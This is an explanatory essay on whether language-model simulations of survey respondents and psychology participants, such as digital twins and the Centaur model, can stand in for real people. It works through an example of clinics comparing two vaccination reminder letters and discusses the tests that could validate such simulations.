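- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer still to those of twins built from demographic facts alone, even though their prompts contained answers to hundreds of other questions.
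- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance.
- Ideological biases: the twins were more inclined than people to think that others are fair, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- Hyper-rationality: as in the hyper-accuracy distortion, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers.

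One of the studies tested whether people stick with whatever option is already chosen for them, which is close to what letter B relies on. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the famous experiment was in the model's training data. A simulation of letter B could therefore overstate or understate the effect, depending on whether the wording resembled a well-known study.

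Newer models did not remove these problems. Peng and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-4.1 and also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. The highest correlation from any version was 0.23.

The lack of variety is partly a consequence of prediction. If a model's information has a correlation of r with people's answers, the guesses that minimise its squared error have a standard deviation only r times as large as people's. With r at 0.29, the best guesses would vary less than a third as much as the answers. A forecaster who wants to be right about each patient should therefore guess near the average. A researcher who wants a realistic population has to put the missing variation back, for example by drawing each answer at random from a range, which makes each guess less accurate. Whether a narrow spread is a fault depends on which of these the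 researcher wants.

### Samples that agree with themselves

In November 2026, Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested whether repeating a simulation is a way to check it. Their paper is summarised in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They ran the same survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three successive weeks, each time with a new human sample. They also generated 21 simulated samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study has 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

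They created the simulated participants in three ways and measured how often each variable passed a test of consistency between weeks.

| How the researchers produced the sample | Consistency between weeks |
|---|---|
| One prompt for a whole batch of participants | 0.59 |
| Participants generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas, then expanded into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

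In Jahn and colleagues' study, the best simulated samples were as repeatable as the human ones. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions, and the more elaborate procedures improved it much less than they improved consistency. Checking only repeatability would have missed this poor agreement.

Larger simulated samples do not remove the error. When Morris and colleagues increased their simulated sample from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The polling-average site 50+1 excludes simulated polls from its averages, partly because they share sources and therefore errors, which averaging would not cancel.

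### Asking in a different way

Defenders of simulation reply that many of these failures come from crude methods. Critics who say that simulated answers vary too little cite studies such as Bisbee's *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), which gave ChatGPT 3.5 short demographic and political personas and asked it to rate social and political groups. Researchers now have better models and can also ask the question differently.

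*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), the Colgate-Palmolive study, compares asking a language model directly for a product rating from 1 to 5 with collecting its written reaction and converting that into a rating. The human benchmark was 57 surveys about personal care products, with about 9,300 responses.

When asked directly to rate products shown as images, GPT-4o gave averages that were all close to 3, with a standard deviation between products of as little as 0.11 points. To measure how similar the simulated and human distributions were, the researchers compared the shares of answers at or below each point on the scale and subtracted the largest difference from 1. Direct ratings scored as low as 0.26, which means the largest difference averaged 74 percentage points. Using written reactions instead of direct ratings raised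 the score above 0.85.

The improvement in ranking products was smaller. Written reactions reached 90 per cent of the agreement that a repeated human survey would show. Direct ratings by GPT-4o reached 79 to 82 per cent with images and about 89 per cent with text descriptions. Direct ratings might therefore work nearly as well for a company that only wants to know which of several toothpastes people prefer. To estimate what share of people would definitely buy one, the company needs the distribution, and according to the research notes in *Synthetic respondents*, even the improved distributions are too narrow for that.

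These figures describe products, so they do not show whether the model can tell which customer wants which toothpaste. The human benchmark was also what people said they would buy, so the same procedure could make simulated ratings of letter B more realistic only as statements of what people intend to do.

### Better data about people

More detailed personal information makes a larger difference. Park and colleagues compared simulations based on demographic facts with ones based on each person's interview and survey answers, and measured several distortions in both.

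| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The richer data removed roughly half of the distortion in each row. The accuracy gap between people with different levels of education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points, smaller than the 3.5-point gap in how consistently these groups repeat their own answers. With better data, a simulation need not be worse for less educated people.

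But none of the distortions disappeared, and experimental effects were still almost five times too large in the typical study. The interviews also didn't help simulate economic games played for real money, in which people chose how much to share or whether to trust a stranger. In these games, every prompted simulation did about as well as assigning each person the average choice, or slightly worse. Attending a vaccination takes time and effort, so it may be more like these games than like giving an opinion about religion or politics.

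Training on human answers helps further. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, by continuing its training on other participants' interviews and answers to the target questions. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey was 75.2 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for the prompted model. Across the eight distortions they measured, it removed a median of 69 per cent of the gap between demographic simulation and real people, compared with 54 per cent for prompting. When they trained it on demographic facts alone, accuracy was only 62.2 per cent, so the personal data improved accuracy more than the fine-tuning did. Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, which sells agentic twins, and a fourth holds shares in it, though they had collected the data and done the first analyses before the company existed.

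*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports progress without individual interviews. Its specialised system predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions held out from surveys of a kind it had trained on, about 4.5 per cent of a group's predicted answers would have had to change to match the human distribution, compared with about 5.6 per cent if every group were given the national figure. The system therefore did better than this simple alternative, which had outperformed the three models in Ratto's test.

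Its advantage did not extend to new questions, where its error was 4.7 per cent, compared with 3.7 and 3.3 per cent for the general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which had only a few examples to go on. Training on past surveys evidently improves predictions for similar surveys more than for unfamiliar ones. Newer general-purpose models are also not reliably better at reproducing the spread of people's answers. In Park's study, the older GPT-4o lost little variety when given demographic facts, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30 per cent.

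Rich data also costs money. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, or about $63,000 for all 1,052. A shorter interview may be enough, since randomly removing 80 per cent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. They still recommend collecting such data only when researchers expect to use the same simulated people for many purposes. The clinics have two letters to compare, and posting both would cost far less.

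## Does the same answer have to come from the same process?

Even if the clinics paid for richer data and their digital twins then matched real patients on averages, spread and subgroups, the twins might still reach their answers in a way that no patient does. Whether this matters depends on what the clinics want to do. They need only a forecast of patients' behaviour to choose between two letters, but understanding the reasons for that behaviour would help them design letters for later winters.

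### When a match is enough

Letter B might raise uptake by 3 percentage points for either of two reasons. Patients may keep the appointment because cancelling it means making a telephone call, or they may write the date in a diary and stop putting the matter off. Suppose one simulation models the first reason, inertia, and another models the second, memory. Both predict 30 per cent uptake for letter A and 33 per cent for letter B, and a real trial confirms these figures. The clinics could use either simulation to choose this winter's letter.

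Next winter, the clinics let patients cancel by tapping a link. The inertia simulation predicts most of the gain will disappear, while the memory simulation predicts it will remain. The trial supported both simulations equally, so the clinics can't use it to decide which prediction to trust.

Like a tide table, a forecast can do without the right process as long as nothing changes that the real process depends on. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) defend such forecasts, provided that the simulation behaves as people do. They compare them to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. It is hard to know which changes matter. Printing letter B on cheaper paper probably doesn't matter, but adding the link might.

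### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduce Centaur, an ambitious attempt to predict human behaviour across many settings, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw in each round, and what they chose. The experiments in this collection, called Psych-101, mostly concern learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

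Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on these sessions. They kept its original weights fixed and added 0.15 per cent as many new ones. During training they scored only its predictions of the participants' choices, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than to complete the experimenters' instructions.

To test Centaur, the researchers kept one participant in ten out of the training data and had the model predict each of these participants' choices from the earlier part of their session. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The score is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Perfect prediction scores 0, and giving two options equal probability scores 0.69. The table converts the scores back into probabilities.

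| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A slot-machine task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems from a law school admission test | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. Its lead on new participants is real but not enormous, and the comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialised models. Researchers normally fit such models to each individual, as Namazova and colleagues point out, but here each used one set of parameter values for everyone. The logic problems are the only test in the table from a type of task that Binz and colleagues deliberately left out of the training data. The extra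 training helped there too, though predictions were much less accurate.

The new story comes from an experiment called the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30 per cent of the time. On the planet, the participant picks one of two aliens, each of which hands over treasure with a probability that slowly changes. Some people repeat whatever last brought treasure, while others take into account which ship usually reaches which planet. For the test, Binz and colleagues used data from a version with magic carpets instead of spaceships.

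They also looked for signs that Centaur's internal states had become more like human brain activity. For 94 people who had performed the two-step task in a brain scanner, they used a regression to predict activity in each brain region from the model's internal states. Centaur's states predicted it better than Llama's. In a second comparison, with five people who read 1,000 short sentences, the extra training raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average, and the improvement was not significant in any single layer.

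Binz and colleagues conclude that one model can capture behaviour across many domains and that such models can guide the development of theories, but they leave a unified theory of the mind as the next step. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the Binz paper had already called Centaur a unified model of human cognition. In *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, a New York Times article, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who took no part in the work, said that Centaur was the first model to do all these kinds of task just as a human subject would.

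### Taking the instructions away

Other researchers soon asked whether Centaur was responding to the tasks at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and altered the text it received. In one of these tasks, participants learn from experience which kinds of tree grow well in each of two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Liu and Ding made three versions of the text:

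- Without instructions: they deleted the description of the task and kept the record of each round.
- Without context: they deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed.
- With a misleading instruction: they replaced the description with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks both without instructions and when misleadingly told to choose J. Given only the keys, it beat them on two of the four. If Centaur depended on understanding the task, its predictions should have fallen to guessing in the versions without instructions or context, and it should have chosen J when told to. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

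The misleading instruction is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the record that followed it still showed the participant pressing other keys as well as J. A person reading that record would soon decide that the participant was ignoring the instruction, and would predict their next choice accordingly. The record also reveals much of the task, since it includes the trees' features and the points each choice earned.

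The version with only the keys is harder to explain away. A model can score well on it by learning people's common habits, such as repeating the last choice or alternating. Using these habits is legitimate in a forecast, but it makes beating the specialised models poor evidence that Centaur represents the gardens, the trees or anything else in the experiment. Xie and Zhu had already found, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that Centaur kept much of its advantage when they removed crucial information from the instructions.

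Liu and Ding also report that Centaur predicted best with the original text in every comparison, so it made some use of what they removed. They say their results do not invalidate the general approach. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compared Centaur to an overprepared student who has picked up tricks for guessing the answers. Centaur's developers had not responded to the criticism when that article appeared.

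In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human thought, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions.

### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

In the tests in the table, Centaur saw everything a participant had done so far and predicted the next choice. Namazova and colleagues show why this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. Machine 1 pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, then machine 2 does. The person notices after a while and switches to machine 2 in round 56. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. But if the rule played by itself, it would choose machine 1 in every round. It predicts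 the person almost perfectly but can't adapt to the change in payouts, which is the ability the experiment measures.

Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play by itself, adding its own choices to the text instead of a person's. In the task with the switch, some runs of Centaur never changed machines, and others seemed to choose at random. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting choices but changed machines more convincingly. The comparison data came from a simple mathematical learning model, not from people, so the result is only indirect evidence about how closely either language model resembles a human player.

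Human data were available for the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines, sometimes with one free choice left and sometimes with six. People with six choices left try the less familiar machine more often, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this pattern when it played alone, although the experiment was in its training data. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, where the sorting rule changes without warning, Centaur too often kept using the old rule or abandoned the right one.

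Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, and they got better results. In the horizon task, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and they judged that it explored to a similar degree. Different patterns of play can produce similar scores, so the two accounts agree more on the score than on the exploration. In the two-step task, some of Centaur's simulated players repeated whatever had been rewarded, some planned ahead and some did both, much like the people in the original study. The simulated participants in many other studies lack this human-like spread of strategies.

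No patient has yet responded to letter B, so Centaur would have to simulate responses without any earlier choices to continue. Its best-known scores are therefore little evidence of whether it could help the clinics. When Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as a digital twin, it also did no better than ordinary language models, probably in part because Psych-101 contains almost nothing about who the participants were. Binz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to add such information.

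### Brain scans and reaction times

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that a person and a model can resemble each other internally because both are responding to the same task. A correlation between a model and brain activity may therefore not show a shared process, though it seems to offer a look at the process that matching choices cannot. When a treasure appears in one round and not in the next, both the participant's brain activity and the model's internal state change. A regression can link these changes even if the person and the model use the information in entirely different ways.

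People usually take longer to choose when the options seem about equally good. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in people's reaction times, compared with 75 per cent for Llama's. Da Pelo and colleagues object on similar grounds that this uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities that Centaur learned from human choices. The finding is therefore mostly a restatement of how well Centaur predicts those choices. Centaur's own computing time depends on the hardware, not on how hard a person would find the choice.

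Da Pelo and colleagues' experiment on the two-step task is less convincing. They gave five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a description of the rewards to consult, without training them on Psych-101. The models' scores corresponded to probabilities of 56 to 58 per cent for people's actual choices, compared with Centaur's 60 per cent. They warn against a strict comparison because they estimated the probabilities by asking each question 150 times and counting the answers. When they removed information about the current round's reward, which participants learn only after choosing, the two models they tested fell to between 50 and 51 per cent, so most of the apparent match had depended on that information.

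### What a prediction leaves unexplained

Orr and colleagues would not accept Centaur as a theory of the mind, or as a step towards one, even if it had passed every test. They argue that a theory of the mind has to rule things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes, but Centaur could learn to reproduce either pattern if its training data contained it. Its success therefore reflects whatever regularities the data contain, and places no limits on what a human mind could do.

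Critics also question how much Centaur's 160 experiments show. Psychologists use separate experiments to study memory, planning or attention, but Centaur predicts the next piece of text in all of them. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) develops this argument. In every experiment the paper examines, Centaur's task is to continue a story about another agent taking part in a study. On this view, its stories may become ever more accurate without bringing psychologists closer to a general theory.

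Orr and colleagues also object that many of the original experiments used pictures or timed displays, while Centaur received a written version. Nobody has given the written versions to people, so researchers can't tell how much of any difference between Centaur and the participants comes from the change of format.

The best answer to these critics is an example in which Binz and colleagues used prediction to improve an explanation. People in an earlier study had chosen between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues proceeded as follows:

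1. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how the participants were choosing. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.
2. They turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. On a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better, it scored 181.7. Centaur scored 72.5, so the choices were more predictable than the formula allowed.
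3. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
4. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting ratings and trusting the better experts. The new formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read it.

The researchers used Centaur's predictions to find where their explanation was failing, then checked the repair against human choices. Centaur did not supply an explanation itself. This is one small case, chosen by Centaur's developers, but it shows that prediction can help with explanation. The clinics could do something similar if a simulation of proven accuracy predicted that letter B would fail with some patients whom their nurses expected it to help.

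### The reasons that simulated participants give

Asking the simulated widower to explain his choice yields only more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that this text describes what produced the choice. For example, he says that he always means to ring and then the week is gone, which supports the memory account of letter B and not the inertia account.

GPT-3.5, for example, reported different politics when Park, Schoenegger and Zhu reversed the order of the answer options. If it had justified either answer by citing the respondent's views on tax or the family, the explanation could have been fluent and consistent with the answer, but it would have omitted the order of the options, which had determined the answer.

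A model may also describe a pattern well without acting on it. Jang and colleagues found that models could describe a distribution of answers but not draw answers from it. Similarly, a simulated patient may define procrastination correctly and then book an appointment at once. The clinics would learn what the model can say about procrastination, which would not answer their question.

People's explanations are unreliable too, and psychologists have long known that people often justify a choice after making it. Chance Jiajie Li, Jiayi Wu and colleagues (2025) respond to this objection in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*. They argue that human justifications, however imperfect, still draw on the person's memories, values and ideas about causes, whereas a language model assembles its justification from patterns in language. They assert this contrast more than they prove it. For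 the clinics, a plainer difference is that a real widower's mistaken explanation is at least evidence about how one of their patients thinks about the vaccine, while a simulated widower is not one of their patients.

A stated reason can still suggest something to test. If the widower says he forgets to ring, the clinics can change the prompt to give him an excellent memory and see whether he still prefers letter B. If his choice never changes, forgetfulness had little to do with it. If it does change, the clinics have learned about the model's process, but they would need to study real patients to learn how patients decide.

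### Building in the process

Li and colleagues propose giving each simulated person an explicit structure of beliefs and causes that shapes its answers and that a researcher can inspect and alter. For example, a simulated person might believe that taller buildings bring more traffic and that better public transport reduces it. Asked about a new plan for housing near stations, the simulation would combine those beliefs instead of writing whatever sounds typical of such a person. If the researcher removed the belief about transport, the simulation's answer should change in a way that follows from the remaining beliefs.

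Li and colleagues illustrate the current fault with a simulated town meeting on flood insurance. Rural residents, coastal residents, planners and low-income tenants all come to support the same subsidy, citing "equity" and "resilience", and leave out the losses that would divide real people. Li and colleagues allow simulated people to be inconsistent, as real people are, but ask that any contradiction have a traceable source. They also propose a test, called RECAP, of whether a simulation's reasoning can be traced, fits the person's background and responds properly to changes. The proposal depends on structures extracted from what people say matching how those people decide, which is an open question.

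Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, take a more mathematical route. Economists and psychologists have equations for how people change their minds, and Cheng and colleagues instruct a language model to follow one. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty and then hears a witness. Three of the possible rules are:

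- Bayes' rule, as set out earlier.
- Conservative updating, which moves only part of the way from the old belief to the one that Bayes' rule gives, here half of the way.
- Grether's model, which raises the likelihood ratio and the earlier odds to powers before multiplying them. Here the power is one half for the evidence, so the judge underrates it, and 1 for the earlier odds, which leaves them unchanged.

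| Evidence | Bayes' rule | Conservative updating | Grether's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as probable if the defendant is guilty | 63% | 47% | 46% |
| 100 times as probable if the defendant is guilty | 98% | 64% | 81% |

A conservative judge and one who follows Grether's model are indistinguishable with the weaker evidence but 17 points apart with the stronger evidence. A simulation fitted to judges who had heard only weak evidence could match them closely and then be badly wrong on new cases, like the two simulations of letter B. Writing down the candidate rules at least lets a researcher find a new case where their predictions differ.

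Cheng and colleagues tested the approach on criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published proceedings cover 1674 to 1913. A language model rated the strength of each piece of evidence, and human raters largely agreed with it. When the prompt described the equations, large models could follow them approximately, but small models could not. Further training on the equations reduced the small models' errors by 26.5 per cent, even for settings of the equations not used in training.

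The researchers then trained small models to persuade simulated judges. Models trained on judges with a variety of updating rules shifted beliefs 2.5 to 12 per cent more than models trained only on judges that followed Bayes' rule. The advantage held when the listener was GPT-5-mini, which had not been told to follow any of the rules.

These results measure how faithfully a language model follows an equation, not whether the equation describes a given person. The equations come from research on human judgement, which makes them a better starting point than a persona prompt, but someone still has to find out which rule a real person uses and with what settings. The clinics would have to fit an equation to their own patients' behaviour. The equation could then do most of the forecasting. The language model would read each new letter and estimate how strongly it encourages a patient to come,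 which the clinics could check separately.

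## Behavioural tests that can support an inference, worked through one example

The clinics can judge their simulation by how well it predicts the behaviour of real patients, whether they build it from equations, interviews or a short persona prompt. A good test is one that faithful simulations usually pass and merely fluent ones usually fail, so that a pass has a likelihood ratio well above 1. A single trial of letters A and B cannot achieve this, because a coin toss would pick the better letter half the time, which limits the likelihood ratio of one correct pick to at most 2.

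Suppose a regional health service plans to test 20 pairs of reminder letters. As with letters A and B, each pair needs about 7,500 patients, or 150,000 in all. A company offers a simulator that predicts what share of patients will come after each letter. The simulator flags a pair if one letter's predicted share is at least 2 percentage points higher than the other's. A rule based on statistical significance would be useless, because the company could make almost any simulated difference significant by simulating more patients.

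### Predictions recorded before the human data exist

Before the letters go out, the company deposits its 20 predictions in a public registry, together with the model, the prompt and the rule for flagging. This means that neither training leakage nor later adjustment can explain a match.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, did this with the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of adults in Baltimore City and Baltimore County. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who answered in 2025 by giving GPT-4.1 that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. In July 2026, before the next survey began, they registered predictions for 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. Then 1,161 residents answered those questions.

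Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by several properties and compared the simulated ranking with the human one. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They also split the residents into random halves and compared the two, to see how much sampling noise limits any prediction.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and residents | Two halves of the residents |
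|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Memory of earlier surveys does not explain the result. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in 2024, and without them the correlation for average answers rose from 0.71 to 0.80. But 22 questions is a small sample, and the 95 per cent interval around the 0.71 runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

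A simulation can pass such a test and still get the answers badly wrong. In Baltimore, 85 per cent of the simulated participants walked a few times a week, compared with 16 per cent of residents. The test also compared different questions. Comparing different wordings of one question would be closer to comparing letters A and B.

A company can still register 30 sets of predictions and advertise the best one, unless the registry shows them all. It can also choose pairs whose outcome anyone could guess.

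### Letters drawn at random from a defined set

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, used a test in which the researcher does not choose the cases. They were addressing the problem that someone who tries enough prompts can nearly always find one that reproduces a given human result. To demonstrate this, they returned to the game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20. They created ten kinds of simulated player, each with an instruction such as "You always pick 17", and mixed them in the proportions that matched the original human data. The mixture fit those data perfectly but failed on variants of the game, where people chose differently.

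They also built a mixture from prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning. It fitted the original data slightly less well, but it predicted the variants better than GPT-4o did without special instructions. A mixture of historical figures fitted the original data poorly, and the procedure gave 89 per cent of its weight to Julius Caesar.

Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games by varying six features, including the lowest and highest numbers allowed, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. They drew 1,500 games at random, recorded the simulated players' choices, and assigned about three people to each game. Exclusions left 4,249 people in 1,490 games. The simulated players had been created months before the family of games was defined.

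To compare two ways of predicting, they scored each game s by

Λₛ = (1/m) Σ [log P₁(yⱼ | s) − log P₂(yⱼ | s)],

where y₁ to yₘ are the choices of the m people who played it, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two methods gave to those choices. Averaging Λₛ over the games and undoing the logarithm shows how many times more probability the first method gave to a typical human choice. This is a likelihood ratio per choice. Here the first method is always the strategic mixture.

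| Rival method | Advantage of the strategic mixture |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, an equation-based model of strategic reasoning | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium, where each player's choice is the best reply to the other's | 1.38 |
| Every allowed number equally likely | 1.22 |

Because the games were drawn at random, the average advantage and its margin of error apply to the whole family, including games that nobody has played. They do not apply to any one game, to other kinds of game, or to people unlike the online workers who took part. The precision depends mainly on the number of games, because each game adds only one observation of how well a method does, however many people play it.

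The health service could define its family in the same way. Four ways of booking, five opening sentences, three signatories and two layouts make 120 letters, or 7,140 possible pairs. If the health service draws its 20 pairs at random, the simulator's record on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy across all 7,140. That estimate would cover letters A and B if both belonged to the family, but it would not cover a text message.

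The draw does not give a fair test if the company tunes its simulator on the drawn pairs and then reports its score on them. Someone who tosses a coin for each of 20 pairs gets 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time. If the company tries 50 prompts that are no better than a coin, and their results are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets 15 or more right. The health service would need to score the final simulator on a fresh draw.

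### Pairs that make no difference

Many changes to a letter have no effect on patients, and a random draw will include some of them. Suppose 8 of the 20 pairs have an effect and 12 have none. The health service tests two simulators. The loose simulator flags 7 of the 8 pairs with an effect and 9 of the 12 without one. The strict simulator flags 7 of the 8 and 2 of the 12.

| | Loose simulator | Strict simulator |
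|---|---|---|
| Real effects flagged | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Null pairs flagged | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.2 | 5.25 |
| 95 per cent interval for the ratio | 0.8 to 1.8 | 1.4 to 19 |
| Confidence in a new pair after a flag, starting from 30 per cent | 33% | 69% |
| Pairs classified correctly | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The strict simulator's ratio of 5.25 is (7/8) / (2/12). A company that published only its successes could claim 7 out of 8 for either simulator. The loose simulator resembles GPT-4 in the large replication of psychology and management experiments, where a significant simulated effect had a ratio of about 1.27.

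With only twenty pairs, the strict simulator's interval is so wide that a flag could raise the clinics' confidence from 30 per cent to anywhere between 38 and 89 per cent. With 200 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 3.5 and 7.9, but the health service would need 1.5 million patients.

The trials can also be wrong. If each has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they will on average detect 6.4 of the 8 real effects and report 0.6 that do not exist. Judged against these results, a simulator that was always right would appear to flag 91 per cent of the effects and 12 per cent of the null pairs, a ratio of only 7.4. This limit has the same cause as the disagreement between the two halves of the Baltimore sample.

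*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used more complicated null cases, in which one attitude might influence an outcome through another. In seven such cases, people showed no significant indirect effect, but in four of those seven, the models' pooled answers did. A researcher using these simulated participants to explore causes would have found four indirect effects that the human data did not support.

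A simulator that never flags anything raises no false alarms, so null pairs are useful only alongside pairs with real effects. The company could also eliminate false alarms by raising its 2-point threshold after seeing the results, so the threshold belongs in the registered prediction.

### Changes in wording and order

A simulation can classify 20 pairs well and still depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with patients. The health service can check for this by changing the wording, but it also needs to know how people react to the same change, because their answers can change too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When asked about Clinton first, 50 per cent of respondents said he was honest, compared with 57 per cent when asked about Gore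 first. For Gore, the figure was 68 per cent when he came first and 60 per cent when he came second.

A faithful simulation's answers should therefore change when people's answers change, in the same direction and by a similar amount, and otherwise stay the same. An early test of nine models covered five known human response biases and three changes, such as typing errors, that do not affect people's answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that the models did not show the human biases, including the tendency to agree with whatever a question states, but did react to changes that do not affect people.

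The order of the answer options causes the most trouble. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put questions from the World Values Survey to nine models and varied the wording and the answer options in ten ways. All nine favoured an answer more when it came last. According to *QSTN* (2025), one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first, while the order affected larger models less. In an extended version of the study, with 18 models and 334,800 simulated interviews, almost all the models showed this bias.

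People also tend to favour the last option in some surveys, so the bias is human-like in direction but not in size. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that order effects in people are generally modest. It reports that reversing the answer scale for a small model moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared several kinds of prompt change across four models and six sets of questions. Consistency was 0.913 when the researchers paraphrased a question and 0.927 when they added spelling errors, but only 0.407 when they reordered the options. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in models that included Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, found almost no effect of option order. With fixed answer options, the models' scores in normal and reversed order had a correlation of 0.93. Newer and larger models may have less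 order bias, but an average score can also stay the same while individual answers move in opposite directions. The company would have to test the model it uses.

Simulated comparisons of two messages have the same weakness. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) starts from the finding that simulated personas answer differently when researchers rephrase a prompt without changing its meaning. Suppose the clinics test letters A and B with five equivalent prompts, and letter B's simulated advantage is 5, 1, 4, −2 and 6 points. With 10,000 simulated patients per letter, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If the clinics had used only the first prompt, they would have reported a clear win for letter B. Treating the five prompts as a sample gives an average of 2.8 points with a margin of about 4.1, so the simulation does not show which letter is better.

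Some changes to the letter should change the predicted uptake. The clinics could keep letter B's friendly tone but remove the booked appointment, or book the patient into a clinic 40 miles away. If the predicted uptake stays the same, the simulator is responding to the tone. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes failures of this kind in stories where a character has a false belief about what is inside a container. Models could go wrong when researchers made the container transparent, so that the character could see the contents.

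Stability under rewording is a poor test by itself, because a simulator that always picks the option labelled B passes it. Reversing the options for half of the simulated participants can also hide an order bias. This is good practice for estimating an average, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* did it. But if a model always picks the last of two options, the reversal produces an even split that looks like a divided population. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that correcting for order and labels moves models' answers towards an even distribution.

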